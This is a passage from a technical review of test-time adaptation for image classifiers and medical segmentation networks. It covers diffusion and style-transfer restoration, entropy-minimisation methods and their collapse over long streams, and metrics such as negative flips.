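DDA consults the classifier only after it has finished the picture. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GDA*, brought the classifier into the restoration itself. Generalized Diffusion Adaptation (GDA) replaces the comparison of broad shapes with three other goals:

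- Style: the picture should match a text such as "photo-realistic", according to CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts fit together.
- Content: the features of each patch should resemble those of the same patch in the incoming image more than those of other patches.
- Marginal entropy: the classifier should give a confident and consistent answer on altered copies of the picture.

To compute the marginal entropy, GDA makes 16 augmented copies of the image with AugMix, averages the classifier's probabilities over them, and takes the entropy of the average. Suppose there are two classes and two copies. If the classifier assigns "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 on both copies, the entropy is 0.33. If it assigns 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, the maximum, even though each prediction is confident. At the end, GDA keeps the restored image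 only if the classifier's prediction on it has lower entropy than its prediction on the original.

Tsai and colleagues tested GDA on ImageNet-C at medium severity, and on three collections with larger changes of style: artistic renditions of objects, sketches, and photographs restyled by program. The accuracies for ResNet-50 and Swin-T were:

| Test set | ResNet-50: none | DDA | GDA | Swin-T: none | DDA | GDA |
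|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 37.3% | 38.9% | 41.7% | 54.3% | 49.7% | 59.4% |
| Renditions | 37.0% | 42.0% | 44.5% | 43.6% | 42.1% | 47.6% |
| Sketches | 23.0% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 29.0% | 27.1% | 35.9% |
| Restyled photographs | 16.5% | 19.2% | 23.0% | 27.3% | 18.8% | 32.3% |

GDA improved both ResNet-50 and Swin-T on all four datasets, while DDA made Swin-T worse on every one. The comparison on ImageNet-C is somewhat unfair to DDA, which ran there with 10 denoising steps instead of 50. On renditions, where DDA ran with 50 steps, GDA still led by 2.5 points on ResNet-50.

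The entropy goal accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, GDA's accuracy on renditions with ResNet-50 was 39.4%, only 2.4 points above no adaptation. But low entropy means only that the classifier is confident, and it can still be wrong. If it gives the highest probability to "speed limit" for a foggy stop sign, the guidance may make the picture look more like a speed limit sign. The final check is unlikely to catch this, because the guidance has already lowered the entropy. GDA also has to compute gradients through the classifier, so it doesn't work with a product that returns only answers.

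### Tissue and ultrasound images

Medical images vary with the laboratory and equipment that produced them. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different colours, and two ultrasound machines give the same tumour different textures. These differences don't reflect the patient's condition, so medical imaging is a natural use for restyling.

In *Stylizing ViT*, Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) restyled slides of lymph node tissue from Camelyon17, a collection from five hospitals. Their model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes each patch's features partly from related patches. In this model, the patches also draw on those of a second image, which supplies the style. The team trained a tumour classifier on images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth. Giving each test image the style of a randomly chosen training image before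 classification raised accuracy from 59.64% to 77.40%.

That gain is large but uncertain, because it rests on three training runs whose results varied widely before restyling, and it was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The classifier was also easy to improve, because Doerrich and colleagues had trained it without data augmentation. On the same test hospital, a classifier trained with random colour changes reached 90.24%, and one trained with both random colour changes and Stylizing ViT's restyled images reached 95.65%. Retraining the classifier is therefore the better option where possible, and restyling at test time is for hospitals that can't retrain. The experiment doesn't show whether restyling would help a classifier that already copes with different stains.

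Such a hospital may have bought a classifier that returns a diagnosis and nothing else. Do-Tran, Le and Huang (2025), in *UI-Styler*, designed their method for this case, using four public collections of breast ultrasound images from different devices. They trained a network on each collection to tell benign tumours from malignant ones, froze it, and gave it images from the other three, which makes 12 cross-device tasks. UI-Styler needs unlabelled images from both devices to learn the restyling. It then works in three steps:

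1. Divide the new image into patches. For each patch, find the most relevant texture in an image from the old device and add it to the patch's features.
2. Compare the result with two learned patterns, called class-aware prompts, one for benign tumours and one for malignant. Add the better match to the features.
3. Turn the features back into an image and send it to the frozen network.

UI-Styler learns the prompts from pseudo-labels, which are the answers the frozen network gives on images from its own device. The second step is there because texture alone can move a benign tumour towards the malignant ones. The table gives the accuracy before and after restyling, and the last row shows each network's accuracy on its own device:

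| New images from | Network for BUSBRA | Network for BUSI | Network for UCLM | Network for UDIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSBRA | – | 71.4% → 75.8% | 64.1% → 75.1% | 56.0% → 72.5% |
| BUSI | 82.6% → 85.1% | – | 65.6% → 74.4% | 73.3% → 74.4% |
| UCLM | 87.5% → 88.8% | 70.0% → 80.0% | – | 63.8% → 71.3% |
| UDIAT | 83.7% → 87.8% | 85.7% → 91.8% | 75.5% → 85.7% | – |
| Own device | 89.2% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 91.8% |

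Accuracy rose on all 12 tasks, from an average of 73.3% to 80.2%. The overlap score of a second frozen network, which outlines tumours, also rose on all 12, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Some test sets are tiny, however. UDIAT has only 49 test images, so its rise from 83.7% to 87.8% is two more correct answers, and the rise for UCLM images on the BUSBRA network is one. The BUSBRA images are the strongest evidence because there are about 560 of them, and restyling them gave the UDIAT network a net gain of 93 correct answers.

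### Lost and invented detail

Restyling an image may change the details a doctor needs. Do-Tran and colleagues note that benign tumours usually have clear boundaries and malignant ones blurred boundaries, but some of the older style transfer methods they tested blurred tumour boundaries, and others left artefacts in the tissue. On five of the 12 tasks, all three rival methods made the diagnosis less accurate than no restyling. When BUSBRA images were restyled for the UCLM network, a method called Mamba-ST reduced their measured distance from the network's training images from 28.5 to 19.3, but accuracy fell from 64.1% to 55.4%.

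Doerrich and colleagues found similar damage when they trained on restyled tissue images. On one tissue dataset, a classifier trained without style transfer reached 76.1%. Adding images from five other style transfer methods reduced this to between 58% and 70%, while adding images from Stylizing ViT raised it to 89.1%. They attribute the difference to Stylizing ViT preserving the anatomy in the images. On photographs of skin disease, where the shift was from lighter to darker skin, no method helped consistently.

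Diffusion models can also add details. When Gao and colleagues restored undamaged photographs, most barely changed, but one of a peacock gained details that were not in the original. They also warn that a model trained on biased data may shift images towards that bias and remove sensitive attributes. For a skin clinic, this could mean restoring a dark-skinned patient's photograph towards the lighter skin in the training set. A person can at least inspect the restored image, which is harder to do with a change inside the network. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer diffusion methods such as FDD and FOCUS try to preserve more of the relevant content by guiding coarse and fine detail separately. DDA limits the harm in another way, by combining the predictions for the original and restored images with equal weight.

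### Errors that the network passes to the image

Class-aware prompts protect the diagnosis only if UI-Styler picks the right prompt. It in effect makes a preliminary diagnosis and strengthens the matching features before passing the image to the network. If that diagnosis is wrong, restyling makes the tumour look more like the wrong class. When Do-Tran and colleagues removed the part of the training that trains UI-Styler to choose a prompt, accuracy on UCLM images with the UDIAT network fell from 71.3% to 62.5%, slightly below the 63.8% without restyling.

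The prompts can also learn the frozen network's mistakes, because they are trained with its predictions as labels. Niu and colleagues warn more generally that a model that learns from its own predictions can reinforce the wrong ones. To test this, Do-Tran and colleagues randomly replaced some of the labels with wrong ones. On one task, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the network ranks malignant tumours above benign ones, was 88.1 with clean labels. It fell to 87.6 with 30% wrong labels and to 86.8 with 40%, just below the 87.3 without restyling.

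This is reassuring about random errors, which are spread over all kinds of tumour and partly cancel, but a network's own errors are rarely random. If it mistakes most small malignant tumours for benign ones, the benign prompt will learn what small malignant tumours look like, and the program may add that pattern to each new image of one. The frozen networks were right on 89% to 94% of test images from their own devices, so the prompts start from fairly good labels. Restyling cannot be expected to fix the remaining errors.

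### Delay and the remaining gap

Restoring images with diffusion is slow. DDA took 13.5 seconds per image on a single graphics card, so 50,000 images would take almost eight days. A faster sampling method cut the time to 2.4 seconds per image but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%. GDA took about 3.5 seconds. A laboratory that examines slides overnight could accept such delays, but a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 50 metres in 3.5 seconds. Methods without diffusion are much quicker. Stylizing ViT restyles a batch within milliseconds, and classification with test-time style shifting took 32 milliseconds in Park and colleagues' tests. Niu and colleagues describe Lens, which adjusts the camera's sensor settings to suit the scene and the network before it takes the picture, so there is less to restore.

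Even good restoration recovers only part of the lost performance. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.6% of clean ImageNet photographs but only 29.7% of badly damaged ones after DDA. On the ultrasound tasks, the average was 80.2% after restyling, against 91.9% for images from the network's original device, so UI-Styler closed a little over a third of the gap. The collections contain different patients, so some of the difference may not be due to the devices. Do-Tran and colleagues also show a tumour that the network misclassified both before and after restyling, because the tumour's structure differed from anything the original device had recorded.

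Part of the gap comes from the restoration itself. Niu and colleagues report that the developers of a method called SDA found that images restored by diffusion were still misaligned with the classifier. SDA therefore fine-tunes the classifier on synthetic images from diffusion models before deployment, so that restored images are closer to what the classifier has learned. This loses the main advantage of restyling, because someone has to retrain the network and test it again.

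## Adapting the network to incoming data during use

An operator can adapt the network to suit incoming images instead of restoring the images to suit the network. This adaptation uses only the unlabelled images that arrive during use. It needs no second model and is usually far quicker than restoring each image with a diffusion model, but the operator can't test each changed version of the network before it is used.

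### Replacing the stored mean and variance

The simplest change concerns batch normalisation, a step that many image networks apply after each convolution. For a feature value x, it returns

γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns in training. During training, the network computes μ and σ over all images and positions in the current batch. In use, it normally applies fixed values recorded during training, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the others.

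The pale-grey channel from the AdaIN example has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 in the training images, but a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 in a foggy batch. Two positions in a foggy photograph have values of 22 and 18. Normalizing them with the recorded training statistics gives 2.4 and 1.6, so the later layers receive high values everywhere. Using the batch's own statistics instead gives 1 and −1, an ordinary contrast between a paler and a darker position.

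AdaIN begins with the same subtraction and division, so this step removes the style of the corruption, which fits the view of Benz and colleagues that corruption is a style shift. At one layer of ResNet-50, they found that the statistics hardly differed between two batches of different clean photographs, but differed more between clean and noisy batches, even when the pictures were the same. Subtracting and dividing by the batch's statistics works only if each batch contains a typical mix of classes. If every image shows a stop sign, the layer will subtract the signs' redness along with the effects of the weather.

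A few images give a poor estimate of the mean and variance. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend the training statistics (μₛ, σₛ) with those of the incoming batch (μₜ, σₜ):

μ̄ = N/(N + n) × μₛ + n/(N + n) × μₜ

σ̄² = N/(N + n) × σₛ² + n/(N + n) × σₜ²

The batch has n images, and the training statistics count as much as N images would. With N = 16, the foggy example becomes:

| Statistics used | Mean | Standard deviation | 22 becomes | 18 becomes |
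|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 10 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Blend with 8 foggy images | 13.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Blend with 48 foggy images | 17.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Foggy batch only | 20 | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

With this blend, adapting to a single image lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 71.4. Eight images lowered it to 65.0, and all 50,000 images with the same damage lowered it to 62.2. Without the training statistics, the network needed about eight images just to match its unadapted score.

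In 2020, Schneider and colleagues tried the method on all 25 pre-trained ImageNet networks in a standard software library. Every family of networks improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE. This result only partly applies to newer networks. The gain disappeared in the networks pre-trained on Instagram images, and the largest of these got 1.6 points worse. Many newer designs, including vision transformers and ConvNeXt, have no batch normalisation to adapt.

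### Lowering the entropy of the predictions

Tent, a method from 2021, replaces the statistics and also adjusts the scales and shifts. For each incoming batch of B images, it computes the mean entropy of the predictions,

H = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σ꜀ p꜀(xᵢ) ln p꜀(xᵢ)

where p꜀(xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives class c for image i. It then takes one gradient step that lowers H. Entropy is low when the network is confident, so Tent makes the network more confident about whatever it already predicts. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, give two reasons why this can help: confident predictions are right more often, and corruption tends to raise entropy.

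These are averages, and a single confident error can do harm. Suppose a classifier gives each sign a score s, and the probability of "speed limit" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A positive score means "speed limit" and a negative one "stop sign". Lowering the entropy pushes s away from zero, in whichever direction it already points, with a strength of s × p(1 − p). Let the only adjustable number be a shift that the network adds to every score. Tent processes the same three images five times, with a step size of 1, which is far larger than in practice:

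| Image | Score at first | Probability of "speed limit" at first | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: speed limit sign | 2.0 | 0.88, right | 0.93, right |
| B: foggy stop sign | 1.0 | 0.73, wrong | 0.83, wrong |
| C: another stop sign | −0.5 | 0.38, right | 0.52, wrong |

The network becomes more confident in its error on image B. Images A and B pull the shared shift upwards more strongly than image C pulls it down, so the network eventually misreads image C too. The mean entropy falls from 0.54 to 0.47 even though the number of correct answers falls from two to one. The pull is strongest at a confidence of about 82%, so a fairly confident error does more damage than a less confident one.

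On average, though, Tent works well over short periods. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested it on all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They restarted from the same WideResNet each time and used batches of 200 images:

| Severity | No adaptation | Batch statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
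| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Across all 75 conditions, replacing the normalization statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and Tent's gradient steps added only 1.1 more. Accuracy improved most under noise, by 26 to 28 points, and least under weather, by about 5.

Tent lowered the network's accuracy in six conditions, and replacing only the statistics lowered it in seven. These were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The largest loss was only 1.1 points, but a road-sign classifier may operate in mild conditions on most days.

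### Filtering the updates or correcting only the output

EATA is designed to keep Tent from learning from bad predictions. It skips images whose prediction entropy exceeds 0.4 × ln C, where C is the number of classes, and images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones. To reduce forgetting, it also adds the penalty λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ is an adjustable weight, θᵢ⁰ is its original value, and Fᵢ is its Fisher information, an estimate of how much the weight matters for the original task. The penalty lets less important weights move more freely.

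EATA's filters need tuning. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that their version of EATA differed from plain replacement of the statistics by only 0.09 points on average, so it was hardly learning anything. Their similarity threshold probably explains this. EATA measures the cosine similarity between each image's prediction and the average prediction, and they rejected any image that scored above 0.05. If C classes are equally common, a fully confident prediction scores 1/√C. That is 0.03 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the image passes, but 0.32 for CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the filter rejects nearly everything.

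LAME, introduced by Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, corrects a network's output without changing the network itself. For each batch, it looks for new class probabilities that stay close to the network's own but also agree for images with similar features. If nine foggy images have similar features and the network classifies eight of them as stop signs, LAME may change the ninth prediction to match. Nothing carries over to the next batch, so errors cannot build up. LAME also needs only half the running time and memory of methods that update weights.

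LAME is designed for streams in which neighbouring images often show the same thing, such as video. Shuffling the images removes most of this repetition. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested LAME on shuffled ImageNet-C images, where it averaged 17.4%, slightly below the unadapted network's 18.2%.

### Small batches and batches dominated by one class

Engineers often cannot choose how many images arrive together or what they show. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared batches of 64 and 10 images on five long test streams. Replacing the statistics gave an average accuracy of 46.4% with the larger batches and 42.1% with the smaller, against 36.4% without adaptation. On DomainNet-126, where a network trained on photographs must recognise objects in other kinds of picture, batches of ten lowered accuracy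 from 54.7% to 49.6%. Small batches also mean more updates for the same number of images, giving Tent and similar methods more chances to go wrong.

Larger batches don't always make Tent more accurate. In tests on six corruptions, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that its average accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.1% as the batch grew from 32 to 128 images, then fell to 84.8% at 512. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates, which may explain the fall.

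Lowering the entropy can also make a classifier worse when one class dominates a batch. Boudiaf and colleagues illustrate this with red and green points on either side of a decision boundary. If the first two batches contain only red points, lowering the entropy moves the boundary away from them, and it can move past the green points. The classifier then labels green points red when they arrive. Similarly, a car on a long road with only speed limit signs could lose its ability to recognise stop signs.

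They also sorted real images by class and ran entropy minimisation at three learning rates. Accuracy collapsed at two of them, and the entropy curves gave no usable warning. Clustering images by class doesn't always do such damage. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) did this in a stream with 1,000 classes, and EATA's accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 47.5%.

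### Collapse over long streams

Most early tests reset the network for each type of corruption, but in service, updates continue for weeks. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that can result. One is error accumulation, in which wrong predictions lead to bad updates, which cause more wrong predictions. The other is forgetting, in which the network loses abilities it had before deployment. Either can end in collapse, where the adapted network is less accurate than the source model and often gives the same few labels to every image.

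Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a test long enough to reveal collapse. Each stream has 7.5 million ImageNet pictures, and each picture has two corruptions. One gradually fades while the other grows, much as fog might turn to rain. They measured the difficulty of every combination beforehand with an unadapted ResNet-50 and kept it constant along the stream, so a fall in accuracy points to the adaptation and not to harder images. The streams come in three levels of difficulty:

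| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Replacing the statistics is stable because nothing carries over from one batch to the next. Tent collapsed at every level, and so did CoTTA, even though it resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step as a safeguard.

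RDumb is a deliberately simple method that adapts with EATA's filtered entropy loss, without the penalty, and restores all the original weights every 1,000 batches. On the medium streams, the same loss without resets ended at 1.1% accuracy, so the resets account for nearly all of RDumb's 38.9%. RDumb matched or beat every more elaborate method that Press and colleagues tested with ResNet-50. In their comparison with EATA on nine networks, RDumb was ahead on seven and at most 0.4 points behind on the other two. On one vision transformer, EATA lowered accuracy from 42.0% without adaptation to 38.5%, while RDumb raised it to 50.2%.

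Results on such streams can depend heavily on the implementation. When Lim and colleagues reran EATA on the hard streams, it scored 0.8% instead of 8.7%, which would count as a collapse.

### Teachers that drift

CoTTA belongs to a family of methods that adapt two copies of the network. The student learns from the incoming images by matching the predictions of the teacher, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's:

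θᵗₙ = β × θᵗₙ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θˢₙ

Here θᵗ are the teacher's weights, θˢ are the student's, n is the number of batches, and β is typically 0.999. Averaging over many versions of the student should smooth out its errors. But the share of the original weights in the teacher is βⁿ, which is 77% after 256 batches, 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000. From then on the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, so their mistakes worsen its predictions, which in turn make the next student worse.

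In September 2026, Sójka and colleagues reported how this affects four teacher-student methods. They ran each method on five long streams with two batch sizes, for a total of 40 cases. In 21 of these, the adapted network ended up at least one point less accurate than the source model. Thirteen of the 21 used batches of ten images, and eight used batches of 64.

A month earlier, Guha Majumdar and Saha had found no sign of collapse in Tent, EATA or plain replacement of the statistics over 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C. The two findings seem to conflict, but the tests differed in several ways:

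| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 256 batches | About 47,000 batches of 64, or 300,000 of 10, on CIFAR-10-C |
| Data | Six corruptions of CIFAR-10-C | All 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, repeated 20 times, and four other streams |
| Methods | Tent, EATA, batch statistics only | Four teacher-student methods, with Tent and others for comparison |

Guha Majumdar and Saha don't state the batch size of their stream, but their published percentages fit batches of 64. The stream would then contain about 16,000 images, compared with three million in the September CIFAR-10-C stream. The August test also offered little chance to see a decline, because only two of its six corruptions were repeated. Plain statistics replacement had the same accuracy on each of them both times, to two decimal places, so the images were probably the same. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise may therefore have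 risen from 74.4% to 76.4% the second time because it had already adapted to those images.

The results also depend on the data. CIFAR-10-C was the mildest of the September streams for the teacher-student methods, which lost a point or more in only one of eight cases. Most of the 21 losses occurred on streams with larger images and more classes.

Tent allows the closest comparison because both teams ran it on CIFAR-10-C with the same learning rate and with source models that were 56.5% accurate at the highest severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha restarted it for each corruption, and it raised accuracy to 81.4%. Sójka and colleagues ran it on the long stream with batches of 64 and measured an accuracy of 20.1%. The length of the stream is the most likely reason for the difference, although the order and variety of the corruptions also differed. A stable run of a few hundred batches is therefore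 poor evidence that a network can keep adapting for months.

Sójka and colleagues found that freezing the teacher, by setting β to 1 so that it stays identical to the source model, removed most of the losses. Only three of the 40 cases ended a point or more below the source model. The student still learns, because it and the teacher receive differently altered versions of each image, and it often becomes more accurate than the teacher. But freezing the teacher slows adaptation. On the long ImageNet-C stream with batches of 64, CoTTA reached 52.8% with a moving teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. However, a moving teacher's advantage may be temporary. A teacher that followed the student more slowly was ahead of the frozen one after 20 repetitions of the stream but far behind it after 100.

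### When to reset

RDumb's scheduled resets can discard useful learning or come too late. Lim and colleagues instead reset part of the network when its predictions become unusually concentrated. For each batch, they average the network's raw scores, turn the averages into class probabilities p₁, …, p꜀, and compute the concentration, Σ pₖ ln pₖ. With four classes, equal probabilities give −1.39, while 0.97 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives −0.17. If the value exceeds its running average, they reset some layers, starting at the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first. The further the value is above the average, the more layers they reset.

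Lim and colleagues added both kinds of reset to ROID, a method that keeps mixing the original weights back into the adapted ones. On the hard streams from Press and colleagues, accuracy was 12.5% with ROID alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with the new method, which still misclassified nearly four images in five. The new method also includes a penalty that restores useful knowledge after a reset, so the timing of resets isn't the only difference between it and fixed resets. On the easy streams, the three were within two points of one another. The gain was largest on the hard streams, and Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small held-out part of those streams.

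Concentrated predictions can also mean that the incoming images show only a few classes. The running average accounts for a lasting imbalance, but a sudden run of stop signs can still trigger a reset. In one experiment, Lim and colleagues made such false alarms more frequent, and accuracy improved. They suggest that a batch with few classes would have produced a harmful update anyway. Other researchers monitor adapting models more directly for a fall in accuracy.

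### Choosing settings without labels

An operator has to choose the learning rate and other settings before adaptation starts. Researchers often choose them using the labels of the test images, which an operator doesn't have. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned Tent separately for each of 12 scenarios, then tested each scenario's settings on the other 11. Some of these settings made Tent up to 66 percentage points less accurate than no adaptation.

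Cygert and colleagues compared several ways of choosing settings for seven methods on five datasets. The results for Tent on CIFAR-100-C show how much depends on the choice:

| How the settings were chosen | Tent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All test labels | 60.2% |
| Most consistent predictions on altered copies | 59.6% |
| 100 labelled test images | 59.2% |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3% |
| No adaptation | 53.6% |

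Choosing settings by entropy fails because Tent already minimises it, so a network can reach the lowest entropy by confidently giving every image the same label. No label-free rule worked well for every method and dataset. EATA ranked second when the researchers chose settings using test labels, but under four of the five label-free rules it fell behind Tent, which has fewer settings to get wrong.

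Settings that work on a short stream may also fail on a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C stream ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with settings borrowed from another dataset and 60.4% with the best settings. Using 100 labelled images to choose the settings was usually enough to come within a percentage point of the best accuracy. A hospital that can have 100 scans labelled should probably do so before it turns adaptation on, even if the adaptation method needs no labels.

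MEMO avoids much of this difficulty by adapting to one image at a time and resetting after each. It was the only method that stayed reliable under every label-free rule. But Sójka and colleagues found that it took 508 seconds to process 10,000 small images, compared with 3.4 seconds without adaptation and about 25 to 41 seconds for the teacher-student methods.

### Adapting under time pressure

Standard tests supply the next batch only after each update finishes, but a camera in use keeps recording during the update. Sreeram and colleagues ran more than 750 evaluations that take this into account, using three kinds of time limit. In one, batches arrive at fixed intervals and the system misses any it isn't ready for. In another, a correct answer counts for less the later it comes. In the third, adaptation has a total time budget, after which the network no longer changes.

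The main experiment combined 16 time limits with the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, for 240 evaluations. CMF, a more elaborate method that also blends in the original weights, had the highest accuracy on ten of the corruptions when time was unlimited. Under time limits, it came first in only 29 of the 240 evaluations and did worse than no adaptation in 79. EATA without its penalty came first in 103 of the time-limited evaluations, but never with unlimited time.

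The reason is the time each method needs. If batches arrive as fast as the unadapted network can process them, the share of all images that a method gets right is the share it processes multiplied by its accuracy on those:

| Method | Time per batch of 64 | Batches processed | Accuracy on those | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Batch statistics only | 41 ms | 97% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
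| Tent | 97 ms | 41% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| EATA without its penalty | 98 ms | 41% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160 ms | 25% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

When batches arrived at a quarter of this rate, the ranking was almost the same as with unlimited time. The rankings also changed with other networks and on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. An operator therefore needs to test methods on the actual hardware and at the actual image rate.

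Stopping an update early can leave a network less accurate than not updating it at all. With a one-second budget, gradient-based methods had to stop after about 20 batches or fewer. All but one of the networks were then 0.1% accurate, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to freezing the networks before their statistics were well estimated. The exception kept the statistics computed during training. These tests restarted the network for each corruption and used shuffled images, so they show the harm from delay but not the risk of collapse over months.

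### Harm to individual cases

Resetting a network to its original weights limits how long an error can last, but even a reset before every image doesn't guarantee that adaptation helps each one. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied networks that outline organs in medical scans. For each patient, they started from the original weights, adapted the network for up to four steps, and compared the outlines before and after. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of their areas.

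On heart scans from another manufacturer's machines, adaptation left the average Dice score across 230 cases almost unchanged, at about 0.849, but lowered the score in 58.7% of them. The improvements were fewer but larger, so they offset the losses in the average.

On prostate scans, the average score improved from 0.738 without adaptation to between 0.746 and 0.753, depending on the number of adaptation steps. To check for local harm, Wang and colleagues divided the area changed by adaptation into connected regions and counted a region as harmed if it contained more errors than before. With two to four steps, harmed regions made up an average of 17% to 26% of the changed area. Improvements elsewhere don't help a surgeon who relies on the outline near a particular nerve.

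They then tried a rule that decides for each patient whether to keep the adaptation. It compares the outlines before and after the first step. Depending on the dataset, it returns the original outline if the changes cover too much of the scan or if they break into many separate patches. The limits come from a small labelled set, but the decision needs no labels. On the heart scans, the rule restored the original outline in 130 of 230 cases and reduced the share of patients with a worse result from 58.7% to 20.0%. The average Dice score was still 0.849, so leaving the network unadapted would have been just as accurate on average and would have made no patient's result worse.

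On the prostate scans, where adaptation helped, the rule removed nearly all of the gain. The average fell back to 0.739, and 10% of the changed area was still harmed. The rule identifies scattered changes better than it identifies which patients will benefit, and none of the signals that Wang and colleagues tested reliably predicted whether a patient's Dice score would fall.

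## Measuring whether a repair worked and what it broke

On the heart scans, the average score hardly changed even though adaptation made most patients' outlines worse. A repaired classifier's accuracy can also hold steady, or even rise, while it misreads signs that the source model read correctly. To find these new errors, an engineer has to run both networks on the same labelled images and compare their answers image by image.

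### Corrections and negative flips

The repair rate covers only the images that the source model got wrong. It leaves out negative flips, the images that the source model got right and the repaired model gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the negative flip rate, which is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of test images.

Suppose a road-sign classifier gets 689 of 5,000 test images wrong. A repair corrects 5% of these errors, about 34 images, but breaks 0.8% of all images, which is 40:

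| | Repaired network right | Repaired network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model right | 4,271 | 40 | 4,311 |
| Source model wrong | 34 | 655 | 689 |
| Total | 4,305 | 695 | 5,000 |

Accuracy falls from 86.22% to 86.10%, although 5% looks much larger than 0.8%. The two percentages have different denominators, and the general relation is:

new accuracy = old accuracy + repair rate × old error rate − negative flip rate

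For this classifier, a 5% repair rate adds 0.69 points of accuracy, so a negative flip rate above 0.69% outweighs the benefit. The same repair rate adds less to a more accurate classifier, so fewer negative flips are needed to cancel the gain. At 97.9% accuracy, it adds only 0.105 points, and six negative flips in 5,000 images are enough to lower accuracy.

Researchers divide the number of negative flips by different totals. *RepTran*'s break rate divides it by the number of images that the source model got right, which gives 40/4,311, or 0.93%, in the example. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) points out that the negative flip rate can never exceed the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare models with different error rates. It therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate and calls the result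 the negative flip impact. In the example, this is 40/695, so the repair caused 5.8% of the remaining errors.

The small fall in accuracy could be chance. The repair changed the outcome for 74 images. If it were equally likely to correct an image or break one, the numbers of corrected and broken images would typically differ by about √74, or 8.6. They differ by only six. McNemar's test is based on this comparison. The engineer can't conclude that the repair lowers accuracy in general, but also has no evidence that the repair raises it.

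Negative flips matter even when accuracy improves, because people and programs adjust to how a model behaves. You et al. give the example of doctors who know which cases an old diagnostic model handles well. If an update introduces errors in those cases, the doctors may trust it where they no longer should. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) makes a similar point about software that processes a model's output.

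### Attacks, groups and classes

A repair can also weaken a network in ways that accuracy on ordinary images doesn't reveal. One measure of this is the attack success rate (lower is better), the share of images that the network misclassifies after a small change chosen to cause an error.

Fairness measures compare groups, such as patients with lighter and darker skin. You and colleagues use the average absolute odds difference:

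gap = ½ × (|FPR₀ − FPR₁| + |TPR₀ − TPR₁|)

TPR is the true positive rate, for example the share of malignant tumours that a network identifies as malignant. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of benign tumours that it identifies as malignant. The subscripts mark the two groups. If the true positive rates are 0.90 and 0.84 and the false positive rates are 0.05 and 0.09, the gap is ½ × (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.05. A network that is equally bad for both groups has a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the accuracy.

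These averages can hide individual losses too. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, inputs on which the old model withstood an attack but the new one doesn't. For backdoor repair, *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes preserving overall accuracy on clean images from preserving performance on each class. If a classifier has ten equally common classes, and a repair raises accuracy by one point on nine of them and lowers it by nine points on stop signs, overall accuracy doesn't change.

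### Test-set leakage

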